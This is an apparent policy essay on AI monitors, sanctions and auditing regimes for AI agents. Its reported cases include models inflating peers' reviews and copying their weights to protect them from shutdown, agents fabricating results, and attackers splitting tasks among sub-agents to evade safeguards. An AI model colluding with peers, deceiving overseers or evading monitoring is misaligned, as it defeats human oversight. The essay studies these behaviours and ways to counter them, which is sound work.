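In most of this research, models judge which of two answers is better, whereas a monitor has to decide whether an agent broke the rules. A developer could test for leniency directly by having monitors built on models A and B review known misconduct by agents built on A and B. Suppose the results were as follows.

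| Share of misconduct missed | A's misconduct | B's misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor built on A | 12% | 6% |
| Monitor built on B | 9% | 8% |

The 12% proves little by itself, because A's misconduct might be harder to spot. But monitor A misses six percentage points more of A's misconduct than of B's, while monitor B misses only one point more of A's than of B's. The five-point difference is the two monitors' combined leniency towards their own models. METR's MALT collection would be a good place to start making this comparison, although it has too few cases of natural misconduct to divide into many groups.

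### Protecting other models from shutdown

Some experiments have found models shielding others more actively. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests of seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. When one agent managed another and assessed its work, the manager might inflate the performance review if it thought a bad one could lead to the other agent being shut down. According to Fortune, the researchers also found models saving another model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

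Dawn Song of Berkeley, the lead author, said that if a monitor protects its peer by not flagging failures, "the entire oversight architecture breaks" (Axios, *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, 2026). This is true when one monitor is the only safeguard, but if several different overseers read the same transcript and any of them can alert a person, losing one does less damage.

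According to Axios, some critics said the results may reflect how the researchers structured the experiment more than cooperation between AI systems. A language model that reads about a colleague facing shutdown may continue the story as such stories often go. It may also tend to avoid recommending any drastic and permanent step.

Varying the scenario could separate these explanations. One version could attribute the poor work to an AI agent facing shutdown, and another could attribute the same work to a human employee facing dismissal. If the manager inflated both reviews equally, it would be showing general leniency rather than solidarity with other AI. A third version could keep the AI agent but replace shutdown with a routine correction. If the manager then stopped inflating the review, the severity of the penalty would be the likely cause.

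The inflated review is a problem for a company whatever the explanation. The company can reduce the temptation by not telling the overseer what its verdict will lead to. An overseer that only has to say whether a test was deleted has less reason to think about another system being shut down, although a capable one might guess the consequences. The DeepMind agents may have been so willing to complain partly because they were asking for cheaters to lose credit or be disqualified, not deleted.

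### What would make reporting more likely

An agent can report only what it has seen. Anderson describes a hacking group that split a campaign among several sub-agents to get past safeguards. A sub-agent given one innocent-looking piece of such a job may have nothing to report. In the DeepMind run, too, far more agents stayed quiet because they didn't know what was happening than because they were complicit. Giving at least one overseer a view of the whole group would probably help more than urging every agent to be vigilant.

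That overseer should come from a different developer where possible. This removes the problem of identical copies, and a company has less reason to train its model to be lenient towards a competitor's model. Familiarity bias and shared training text would still be problems. A developer that can't let an outside model read its confidential transcripts could at least use a different model of its own and compare the two models' verdicts on a sample of cases.

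The overseer also needs a reason to look for misconduct. Prover-beta had one after it lost its problem. But competition can also encourage false accusations, because an agent gains if it gets a rival disqualified. Rewarding an overseer for the number of reports it makes would have a similar effect. A developer could instead reward reports that a person has confirmed, penalise false ones, and plant known misconduct to measure how often the overseer fails to report it. The overseer's reward shouldn't depend on whether the target finishes its task, since that would give both a reason to ignore a shortcut.

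Reports also need to reach somebody. In the Hugging Face incident, the few agents that considered alerting a person all decided against it, according to George Ingebretsen, who is quoted on METR's findings in Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen*. METR (2026) notes that its data is missing a small part of the relevant activity, so there may have been others. Still, the contrast with DeepMind's 24 objectors is large. The DeepMind agents had a feedback channel and were competing for problems, while the agents in the attack were mostly helping one another with tasks they couldn't solve as instructed. Either difference might explain some of the gap.

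Hotlines for agents began to appear in September 2026. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) covers one, and Cadena 3 describes two. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, created the AI Contact Hotline for agents that can read web pages but not send messages. The agent writes its report into the address of the page it requests, and the returned page contains the reply. OpenAI's agents had used a similar method to post on the German wiki. The other hotline is for agents with full internet access. It also accepts reports from people and lets the sender make a report public.

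These hotlines let an agent bypass a developer that would rather not know about a problem. But a company that follows standard security advice will let its agents reach only approved addresses, so the hotline won't work unless the company approves its address. The company may hesitate to do so, because its secrets could leak through the same connection. The hotline's staff would also receive an accusation without the transcript, so they would have trouble telling a real report from a mistaken or malicious one.

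A channel inside the company avoids most of these difficulties, since the person who receives the report can open the transcript at once. But it depends on the company being willing to act on bad news. Companies could offer both, with the outside hotline as a fallback for reports that get no response.

Agents would also need to know that somebody reads their reports. In the DeepMind run, the agents that switched to cheating did so after concluding that nobody was enforcing the rule, so a visible response to the first complaint might have deterred some of them.

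## What powers should AI police have, and who would check them?

The DeepMind agents that objected to cheating could complain but had no power to stop anyone. AI police could have that power and more. How much power they should have depends largely on what happens when they are wrong, because even a good monitor raises many false alarms.

### Seven powers

An overseer could record what a target does, report it, ask a person to decide, pause the target, block one of its actions, restrict its standing, or punish it. A target's standing is what others will let it do when they deal with it, such as place orders on credit.

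| Power | Cost of a wrong decision | Can anyone undo it? | What the target's owner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Private information sits in a log | Yes, by deleting it, unless someone has copied it | A published rule on what the overseer keeps and for how long |
| Report | Suspicion, and an investigator's time | Mostly, if a correction reaches everyone who got the report | A copy of the report and a chance to answer it |
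| Ask a person | Delay, and some of a reviewer's attention | Yes | A deadline for the answer |
| Pause | Lost time and half-finished work | Usually, but not a missed deadline | Immediate notice, and someone on duty who can restart the agent |
| Block | A legitimate action doesn't happen | Only if the action is still useful later | The rule, the evidence and a quick second decision |
| Restrict standing | Lost business with many parties at once | Slowly, because each party must accept the correction | Warning and time to fix the problem, except in emergencies, and an outside appeal |
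| Punish | Money, a licence or a reputation | Money can go back, but a reputation may not recover | A hearing before the penalty, written reasons and an independent judge |

Pausing and blocking are hardest to set rules for, because they may have to happen before anyone can hear the owner's side. Suppose *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *H* is the harm that stopping the agent would prevent, and *C* is the cost of stopping an innocent agent. Stopping is worthwhile if

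pH > (1 − p)C

In the earlier example of a million runs, a single check produced about 53 false alarms for every real one. Halting an agent at every alarm would make sense only if a correct halt prevented more than about 53 times the harm that a wrongful halt caused. After three independent checks, there was one false alarm for about seven real ones, so a correct halt would need to prevent only about a seventh of the harm that a wrongful halt caused. The company could therefore let its first monitor only record and report, and allow a halt only after the third check.

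Requiring a person's approval can fail without anyone noticing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI agents, warns that reviewers who face too many requests tire and start approving by reflex. Under its design, each approval records who gave it, and too many requests lead either to tighter limits on what the agent may do or to a second approver. The paper concedes that the design can't ensure that people think carefully about what they approve.

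### A monitor halts a hospital's scheduling agent

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to book operations. One morning, a burst pipe closes two operating theatres, and a manager messages the agent to rebook the day's 40 patients. The agent cancels all 40 bookings and starts making new ones. A monitor run by the hospital's software supplier detects 40 cancellations in a minute. It has no access to the manager's message, so it classifies the cancellations as sabotage and halts the agent. By then the agent has rebooked 15 patients, which leaves 25 with no appointment.

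Recording or reporting the cancellations would have caused the hospital almost no disruption, and asking the duty manager would have taken a minute. Because of the halt, a clerk has to phone 25 patients, some of whom have fasted overnight, which takes an hour and forty minutes at four minutes a call. Restarting the agent is easy, but a surgeon's free slot at eight o'clock may have passed by then.

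The halt did harm partly because it came in the middle of the job. The hospital would have been better off if the monitor had stopped the agent before the first cancellation or let it finish. Blocking further cancellations but allowing new bookings would also have been safer than pausing everything, although blocking is usually the stronger power. An agent that does urgent work therefore needs stopping points that its owner has chosen in advance.

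The duty manager needs a notice within seconds that lists the suspicious action, the rule it seemed to break, and the bookings the agent had changed. The manager should also be able to restart the agent without waiting for the supplier's office to open. If the supplier still suspects sabotage, it could ask a second hospital employee to confirm the restart. A slower review can later correct the record and decide whether the supplier owes compensation.

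The damage would spread if the supplier also warned other organisations. The blood bank and the ambulance service might stop accepting the agent's requests, even after it was restarted, and the hospital would have to persuade each of them that the warning was wrong. A fine, by contrast, could be delayed until a hearing without putting any patient at risk.

When shutting an agent down completely would cause serious loss, the system proposed by Blycha and colleagues can narrow the agent's authority instead. The parties agree in advance how much warning the owner gets and how long the owner has to fix the problem. A hospital, for example, should negotiate these terms before it connects the agent, because it will have little time to argue once a problem arises.

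### Letting other agents impose the sanction

Blycha and colleagues also suggest a way to restrict an agent's standing without a central police force. In their system, a registry ties every agent to an identified person or company, and machine-readable contracts set out what each agent may do. A separate program checks each legally significant act against those contracts before it takes effect, and can allow the act, refuse it or refer it to a person.

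Blycha and colleagues borrow the sanction from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the BaMbuti of the Ituri forest in central Africa. During a hunt, a man named Cephu set his net in front of everyone else's so that the game would reach him first. The band took back the meat, and for several hours nobody would speak to him. Even a youth who was not a great hunter refused him a chair. That night Cephu joined in the singing, and the band accepted him again. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that critics accuse Turnbull of idealising the BaMbuti, and they use the story only for the structure of the punishment.

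In the version for AI, an agent that observes a breach while dealing with another agent reports it. Once the report is verified, each party that deals with the offender restricts those dealings in proportion to the breach, and lifts the restrictions when the offender's owner has made amends. For example, if a supplier's agent billed several customers for goods that never arrived, those customers' agents might refuse any invoice from it above $1,000 until the supplier paid refunds.

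Blycha and colleagues say it is unknown whether disapproval from other agents would change an agent's later conduct. They expect the answer may differ between an agent that directs others, a sub-agent created for one task, and agents from different companies. They want simulations that compare a duty to report with a system in which only the injured party enforces the rules, to measure how much the duty would improve detection and how many of the reports would be false or collusive. They also invite commercial discussions with governments and companies that might adopt their system, so tests by outsiders would be more convincing than their own.

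A sanction such as a $1,000 limit on invoices could be useful even if disapproval doesn't change the agent's behavior. The limit reduces the damage a dishonest agent can do. The owner also loses business, which gives them a reason to fix or replace the agent.

Verification is a bigger problem. The whole band could see where Cephu had put his net, and they knew him well. With AI systems, though, two companies may hold conflicting logs of the same transaction, and a competitor gains if a false accusation succeeds. Until someone has checked the logs, a report should lead to an investigation, not a restriction, unless waiting would be dangerous.

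An owner might also discard an agent with a bad record and start a new one. The registry is meant to prevent this by linking agents to their owners and letting the registrar refuse new registrations from an owner whose agents have lost their authority. But the registrar could then shut a company out of the market, so the company needs a right of appeal against the registrar as well.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) explains that refusing to deal with bad agents can't replace law because it works only where people can choose whom they deal with. A pedestrian struck by an AI-operated vehicle never chose to deal with it, and neither did the patients in the hospital example. A deceptive agent may also present false credentials, and some customers would rather not check them because checking takes time and may lose them business. The paper argues that the law should eventually require AI that acts in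 public to do so through registered legal entities.

Punishment also has to reach a person or company, because an agent has no money of its own. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent's provider set money aside and promise that the agent will follow certain rules. A program on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, holds the promises and the money. If a user reports a violation and the system verifies it, the user gets the money.

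This gives users a reason to report and limits the penalty to an amount the provider accepted in advance. But the rules have to be precise enough for a program to check, and a rule such as "act reasonably" would be much harder to check. The program also needs facts that many agents leave scattered through ordinary conversation. When Hua and colleagues made agents produce structured records of what users had authorised and what the agents did, the system detected violations in 79.8% of the runs that contained them.

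Ordinary insurance might improve behaviour less than a deposit would, because it spreads the cost of misconduct. A provider that could lose its own deposit has a more direct reason to be careful. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that insurance against cyberattacks does not seem to have led companies to improve their security much.

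### Who guards the guardians?

One argument against AI police is the old question of who guards the guardians. If AI systems need oversight because they may be mistaken, deceptive or open to misuse, then an AI overseer needs it for the same reasons, as does any AI that oversees the overseer, and the chain never reaches a system that people can simply trust.

Several guardians could check one another. Blycha and colleagues propose a system in which the other party to a deal runs its own check on each act, and some acts need approval from several separately run checkers. They also suggest building the overseer on a different model from its target. These measures make it less likely that an error or a dishonest system will go unnoticed, provided the guardians don't share the same faults. But the regress remains, because someone still has to find out whether the whole group is reliable and decide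 which guardian is right when they disagree.

A second answer is to give people the final say through an off switch, which Etzioni and Etzioni want on every guardian. In R Street Institute's *Experts*, Etzioni calls this the best anyone can hope for.

Whoever holds the off switch has authority over the guardians, which ends that part of the regress, but that person still has to know when to use it. If a guardian hides misconduct, its reports will look fine and nobody will have a reason to switch it off. People can also use the switch to escape oversight, as an executive whose agents are breaking the law would want to do. Using a company's off switch should therefore automatically notify someone outside the company.

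Regular tests with planted misconduct let people check a guardian AI even when they can't judge its findings themselves. Because the tester planted the misconduct, they know the right answers without relying on the guardian or another AI. If the guardian catches all 60 planted cases, the tester can be about 95% confident that it misses no more than 5% of similar cases.

For the kinds of misconduct tested, checking a guardian with planted cases ends the regress of guardians watching guardians about as firmly as anything can. It provides little evidence about misconduct that nobody thought to plant, or about a guardian that recognises the tests. Testers should therefore vary the cases, mix them with real work, and include harmless ones to measure false alarms.

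Published records would let outsiders do some of the checking. Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute argues that if a guardian's inputs and functions are public, in a sense "everyone watches the watcher". Most people will never read the logs, so the checking would fall to the journalists, researchers and competitors who do. Full publication would also expose private data and show dishonest agents what the guardian looks for.

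The registry that Blycha and colleagues propose links each entry to the one before it, so anyone who holds an earlier copy can detect a later change. But they acknowledge that outside tests can't show whether the registry publishes every record it holds. A tester could partly check this by planting a violation and looking for it in the published log.

Another approach limits what a guardian can do, so that its failures do less harm. Blycha and colleagues would let a guardian that learns from experience narrow an agent's authority, refer an act to a person, or ask for another approval. It could never give an agent more authority than people had already granted. If it made a mistake or colluded with the agent, it might fail to stop a harmful act, but it couldn't authorise one that the fixed rules forbid.

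This weakens the regress argument, which depends on every new guardian being as dangerous as the system it watches. A guardian that can only report may fail to report a problem, but it can't halt a hospital's bookings. People can plant cases to test whether it reports them, and a person can handle the reports. A guardian that can shut down agents across a whole industry needs much more supervision. Even the power to narrow an agent's authority can do harm, since an agent that wrongly loses authority may be unable to do what its owner has promised. Blycha and colleagues therefore propose that the contracts limit an overseer's powers.

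### Watching agents means watching their users

A monitor that reads everything an agent does also reads much of what the agent's user does. Someone may ask an agent to compare divorce lawyers, explain a diagnosis, or help prepare a complaint about an employer. A company that monitors its agents for data theft would collect these requests too, even if it had no interest in them.

The company could delete innocent transcripts soon after checking them, and forbid managers from using the rest to investigate employees. Watney suggests making organisations liable for breaches of the data they hold, to discourage them from collecting more than they need. He was discussing consumer data, but the same rule would suit a monitor's logs.

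Blycha and colleagues propose a system in which the parties choose by contract how much access to give the network that compares their records. It can have access to everything, to basic details with the contents encrypted, or only to coded commitments that reveal nothing readable. More privacy leaves less evidence. For example, only a monitor that read the payroll agent's email could have noticed the medical records in it. A sensible compromise is to let software read the contents but show them to a person only after a specific alarm.

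Turchin accepts surveillance on a far larger scale, covering everyone who might build dangerous AI. Campedelli suggests police agents that step in when another agent's behaviour crosses a set threshold, but warns that they could create new forms of surveillance or control that are open to abuse. He also points out that harmful behaviour is hard to define because many AI systems are opaque.

Turchin can argue from the size of the danger for watching anyone who has the means to cause it, but not for reading a hospital's bookings or a divorce letter. His system would have trouble keeping to that limit, because the list of possible builders would grow as dangerous AI became easier to build. A system that can find a secret laboratory can also find a journalist's source. Campedelli recommends drawing on criminologists' work on accountability, legitimacy and proportionality in policing. Under a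 proportionality test, a government would first have to show that a narrower measure, such as monitoring the largest data centres, would not be enough.

The risks also depend on who runs the overseer. A state can demand records from everyone and back its decisions with force, but its victims may find it hard to get redress. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prisoner in a US state whose warden unlawfully denies him medical treatment. The prisoner can sue a human warden for damages, and the state will probably pay. If an AI warden deceives the medical staff into withholding the treatment, the prisoner can't sue it, because it is not a legal person. He may also have no claim against the staff, who didn't know, or against the state, which may be immune from lawsuits. A company could have the same problem if an AI police officer wrongly shut down its AI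 agent, so a state should name a responsible official and waive its immunity before it gives AI such powers.

A developer usually has its agents' transcripts already, so its monitor may collect little new information. But the developer may overlook its own model's faults or use what it learns about its customers' businesses. Customers need a contract that limits how the developer uses the transcripts, and an outsider who can test the monitor with planted cases.

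A company monitoring a competitor's AI would have more reason to find faults, but also more reason to invent them. It could learn the competitor's prices and plans from the transcripts, then damage the competitor's reputation with a false report. Rivals should therefore only be allowed to report what they observe in their own dealings, and a neutral body should verify the reports before anyone acts on them.

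### Building agents that obey the law

AI agents would need less policing if they refused to break the law. Cullen O'Keefe set out this idea in a series of forum posts, *Law-Following AI*, and developed it with colleagues in a 2025 law review article of the same name. They argue that agents in high-stakes roles should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, refusing illegal orders and avoiding illegal means of carrying out legal ones. The law would place duties directly on the agents without giving them the rights of a person.

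The article argues that if a state could rely on agents to obey the law, it would need fewer investigations and have less reason to intrude on their users' privacy. It also questions how well penalties imposed after a violation would work, because it may be hard to detect lawbreaking by a sophisticated agent or to prove that the agent caused the harm. A company may also be unable to pay, and a government may be immune.

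An owner may also prefer not to know how its agent makes money. If the agent finds an illegal way to raise profits and hides it well, the owner gains by not investigating closely.

Critics make two main objections to law-following AI. The first is that nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI system will follow the law. The second is that enforcement could provide most of the benefits without it, because AI police might detect crimes and infer motives better than human police can, and courts could hold the owners of AI systems responsible. People who want to break the law would also avoid law-abiding agents.

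Supporters can reply that AI police would also have to work out whether an agent's behaviour was illegal. If an AI system can do that for the police, an agent can do it before it acts. This is a good answer to doubts about whether AI can understand the law, but an agent that knows something is illegal may still do it. AI police face a similar problem, since they are useful only if they reliably do what the police want.

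O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with any AI agent that has no verified record of following the law, and that AI chips could be designed not to run such agents. They also suggest making some contracts voidable if a lawless AI agent persuaded a person to sign them. All of these measures depend on a reliable way to tell which agents follow the law.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns that without ways to detect strategic behaviour, the scheme could reward agents for appearing lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues would require certain agents, especially those in sensitive government roles, to reach a minimum score on a test of lawfulness before use. AI auditors would probably do much of that testing, and AI monitors would have to check whether the good behaviour continued. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect that governments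 may need AI agents to oversee private ones. The proposal would therefore still need AI police, though they would have less work to do.

Someone would also have to decide which laws the agents must follow, and how strictly. O'Keefe and colleagues think that obeying every law might be too burdensome, and that even a law-following agent may occasionally have to break one. The workshop proceedings give the example of privacy rules that regulators now enforce selectively. If software enforced these rules everywhere, they could have effects that legislators never intended.

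An agent must also interpret unclear laws. It could predict how a court would rule, but the prediction mustn't assume that the agent can bribe the judge or hide evidence. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about who would control that interpretation. If one district judge could change how every law-following agent reads a statute, thousands of companies' agents might change their behaviour overnight. That judge would have more immediate power than most police forces, so an appeal court should have time to review the ruling before agents adopt it.

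If law-following agents succeed, AI police should have weaker powers. Suppose these agents cut misconduct in the earlier example from one run in 1,000 to one in 10,000. A monitor with the same error rates would raise about 526 false alarms for every correct one, up from 53. Stopping an agent at every alarm would be worthwhile only if each correct halt prevented more than 526 times the harm caused by a wrongful one.

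## How do AI auditors fit with present audit laws and practice?

The new laws on auditing AI developers assign the work to people and organisations. None gives AI systems an official role in an audit or forbids human auditors from using them. California's statutes use the term "AI auditor" for a person or firm that audits AI systems, not for software that does so.

### What the legal texts require

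The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, has the strictest audit duty. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on public reporting and safety frameworks, which are written plans for managing catastrophic risks. The Act does not explicitly require the third party to test any model.

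The third party gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditors to read these on its premises without taking notes or making copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

The audit report must name the staff involved, describe the method and carry a lead auditor's signature. So a person has to take responsibility, although the Act doesn't explicitly bar a machine from being the third party. The audit provisions don't mention AI tools, but an auditor who used one would presumably have to describe it as part of the method.

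State officials may find it hard to check that description. The developer can redact the report before handing it over, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

The Illinois law also affects developers that run AI monitors. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A single alarm from a monitor whose alarms are 98% false probably wouldn't start the 72-hour period. A developer could delay the deadline by leaving alarms unread, so an auditor should check how quickly staff open them.

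California regulates auditors but does not require developers to hire them. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), any "person, partnership, or corporation" that audits compliance with state law on AI systems must register with a state agency from 2029. Registered auditors must explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods, tell clients what they could not assess, and keep the documents that support their results for ten years. The law does not mention AI tools, but these duties would apply to auditors who use them. For example, a firm that advertised its software as catching 95% of reward hacking would have to explain how it got that figure.

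California's other law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the same agency designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk. A press release from the state senator who introduced the law calls the scheme voluntary. A developer might still want such an audit because a court can consider it in a lawsuit over harm, though it doesn't decide the case. Applicants must list the "technologies" they propose to use, which would presumably include a program such as Petri, though the law does not mention AI tools by name.

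Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also demand access to the model through an API (a connection that lets software send requests to the model) or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

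The power in Article 92 suits an AI auditor better than the Illinois audit does, because automated tests need a model to query. Some tests need more access than an ordinary customer has. For example, not every API allows Petri's prefilling. Article 92 does not mention evaluators using AI tools.

The White House accord of September 2026 creates no legal duties, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, which will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). *US AI accord* (Business Standard) notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet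 to write the standards themselves.

| Text | Binding? | Who audits | Access | AI tools in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, on large developers from 2028 | A third party, with a lead auditor who signs | All materials reasonably necessary | Not mentioned |
| California AB 1405 | Yes, on auditors from 2029 | A registered person, partnership or corporation | None granted | Not mentioned |
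| California SB 813 | No developer has to take part | A designated person or organisation | None granted | Not named, but applicants list their "technologies" |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Yes, enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission or experts it appoints | The model, including source code | Not mentioned |
| White House accord | No | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Not specified | Not mentioned |

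Illinois will let a developer comply with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules, but only if the federal document requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The accord is very unlikely to qualify.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Companies have moved faster than the law. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to do so. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

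CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

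Other evaluators get less access than the six METR researchers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing only the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A tier between these two would give evaluators more information than SecureBio gets and let them publish without approval. As of mid-October, OpenAI had promised to match Anthropic's step but had not yet done so, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

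METR's terms are much better than those it had at OpenAI in the summer, when it could examine only an agreed period and list of questions, but the company still had to grant them. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. The two companies also choose their own reviewers, whereas under the EU law the Commission chooses them.

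Anthropic has also hired Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also says there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. A large multi-year partnership will make financial independence harder to demonstrate, particularly for a firm that also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

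Auditors embedded in an AI company may lose their independence. For the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo expects embedded auditors to make friends at staff drinks and then find the company hard to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

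But Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents can be as useless to them as none. Auditors who stay outside the company avoid becoming friends with its staff, but they also miss the chance to talk with them. The same problem arises with government inspectors who work inside banks, and Anthropic compares METR's team to these inspectors. Rotating the auditors, as some bank supervisors do with their inspectors, would reduce the risk of capture, but newcomers would have to learn how the company works.

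The team also has only six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the team will spend most of its capacity just keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports. Six people reading full time would have needed about 11 years to get through the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack.

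### METR's call for investigations into causes

Annual audits and embedded evaluators mostly check whether a company's safeguards work. METR also wants someone to find out why agents misbehave. The Decoder reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, the agents invented results or tried to hide what they had done. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations.

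These researchers would try to establish what motivated the agent, whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. METR says they would need to interview staff, read complete transcripts, run the models involved in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier cases. It estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

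AI can do much of this work. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could have run the agents a thousand times on a version of ExploitGym without the impossible tasks. If the cheating had nearly disappeared, the impossible tasks would have been an important cause. If it had continued, investigators would have had to examine the training more closely, using a language model to search millions of records for agents that cheated and still earned a reward.

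The most direct way to test whether particular training data caused a behaviour is an ablation test, in which researchers remove that data, train the model again and see whether the behaviour goes away. This is also the hardest test for outsiders to run, because only the developer has the data and, usually, the computers. An independent team would need the developer to run the experiment or provide what they lack. A legal right to documents alone would not get investigators this evidence.

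### What an AI auditor can add

The obvious use for AI in these audits is reading records. Under the Illinois law, an auditor will have to judge whether a developer has followed its own framework. If the developer promises in its framework that staff will review every serious alarm within 24 hours, software can compare when each alarm in the year was raised with when someone opened it. A human auditor could then spend the visit asking about the alarms that weren't opened in time.

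Another advantage of AI auditors is that they can repeat tests. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Models tended to answer more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning, when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory. An embedded evaluator who tests a model from a company account may therefore see unusually careful behaviour.

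The effects were small on average, so they are hard to measure by hand. If a model misbehaved in 12% of tests for an ordinary customer and 10% for an employee, an auditor would need about 3,800 tests under each identity to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An AI auditor can run that many, but it can't easily tell why the rates differ. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, newer ones no longer do.

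Chiodo concludes that auditors must sample what a model does when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt objects that a random sample of past interactions won't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, because real samples and invented scenarios reveal different failures. A sample from real work can show that a model behaves worse with customers than in tests, but only an invented scenario can show what it would do with access that no customer has yet given it. An auditing firm could use AI to review real transcripts and to run invented scenarios, if the developer provides the transcripts as well as the model.

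AI auditors can also work between audit visits. If a developer changed its monitor's settings in February and introduced a fault, the fault could go unnoticed for ten months, until the annual audit in December. An automated test that hid 20 known cases of misconduct in the monitor's workload every night would reveal it much sooner. If the change cut the monitor's detection rate from 95% to 70%, the average number of missed test cases would rise from one a night to six. The White House accord calls for outside auditors to check whether monitoring works as intended, but it doesn't specify how often.

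Continuous checks would also help with the task Amodei had in mind, confirming that companies slow down when they promise to. A developer could pause its training runs during an annual visit and restart them afterwards. That would be harder if software compared the developer's computer use with its declared training runs every day, provided the developer couldn't leave some computers out of the records.

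### What it cannot supply

An AI auditor can't take legal responsibility. If it misreads a log and the lead auditor signs the report, the lead auditor is responsible for the error. California can remove an auditor from its register and refer the case to the attorney general, which gives audit firms a reason to check their software's findings.

AI tools do not solve the shortage of experts either. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody else can audit that role's work. An AI tool might let one specialist in training methods review more work, but the firm still needs the specialist to decide whether a finding matters. Without its specialists, the firm's lead auditor would be signing conclusions that nobody there could defend.

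A harder problem is that, according to Krywko, no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. The Illinois law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and California's AB 1405 requires recognised industry standards where suitable ones are available. An AI auditor can establish that staff reviewed 97% of serious alarms within 24 hours, but without such a standard it can't decide with any authority whether 97% amounts to substantial compliance or whether 24 hours was soon enough.

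Developers in Illinois write their own frameworks, so they can make vague promises, which are easier to keep than precise ones. A promise such as "We monitor our agents appropriately" gives an auditor almost nothing to test. An AI tool might make this problem worse by producing hundreds of pages of measurements that look rigorous but aren't tied to any requirement. Legislators or standards bodies could help by setting a few measurable requirements, such as the share of agent activity that monitors must cover and how often someone must test those monitors with planted misconduct.

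Independence also depends on the auditor's relationship with the client. AB 1405 forbids auditors from evaluating systems that they designed or operated for the client. A company that installed an AI monitor for a developer therefore could not audit that monitor, even if it used a different AI tool for the audit.

### Auditors that run on the audited company's model

METR's investigators used OpenAI's model and free credits to study OpenAI's agents. This was a reasonable compromise for a single urgent investigation, but an auditing firm that worked this way every year would have trouble calling itself independent.

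It is not clear how the laws would treat such a firm. Illinois bans a "financial interest" in the other party but allows payment. Free credits look more like payment, which would be lawful as long as it didn't depend on the audit's result. California's SB 813 has a stricter test. The state agency must consider whether a verification organisation has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. A firm that would have to stop work if the developer closed its account seems to fail that test. The agency has until 2028 to publish its criteria and could settle the matter by mentioning AI tools in them.

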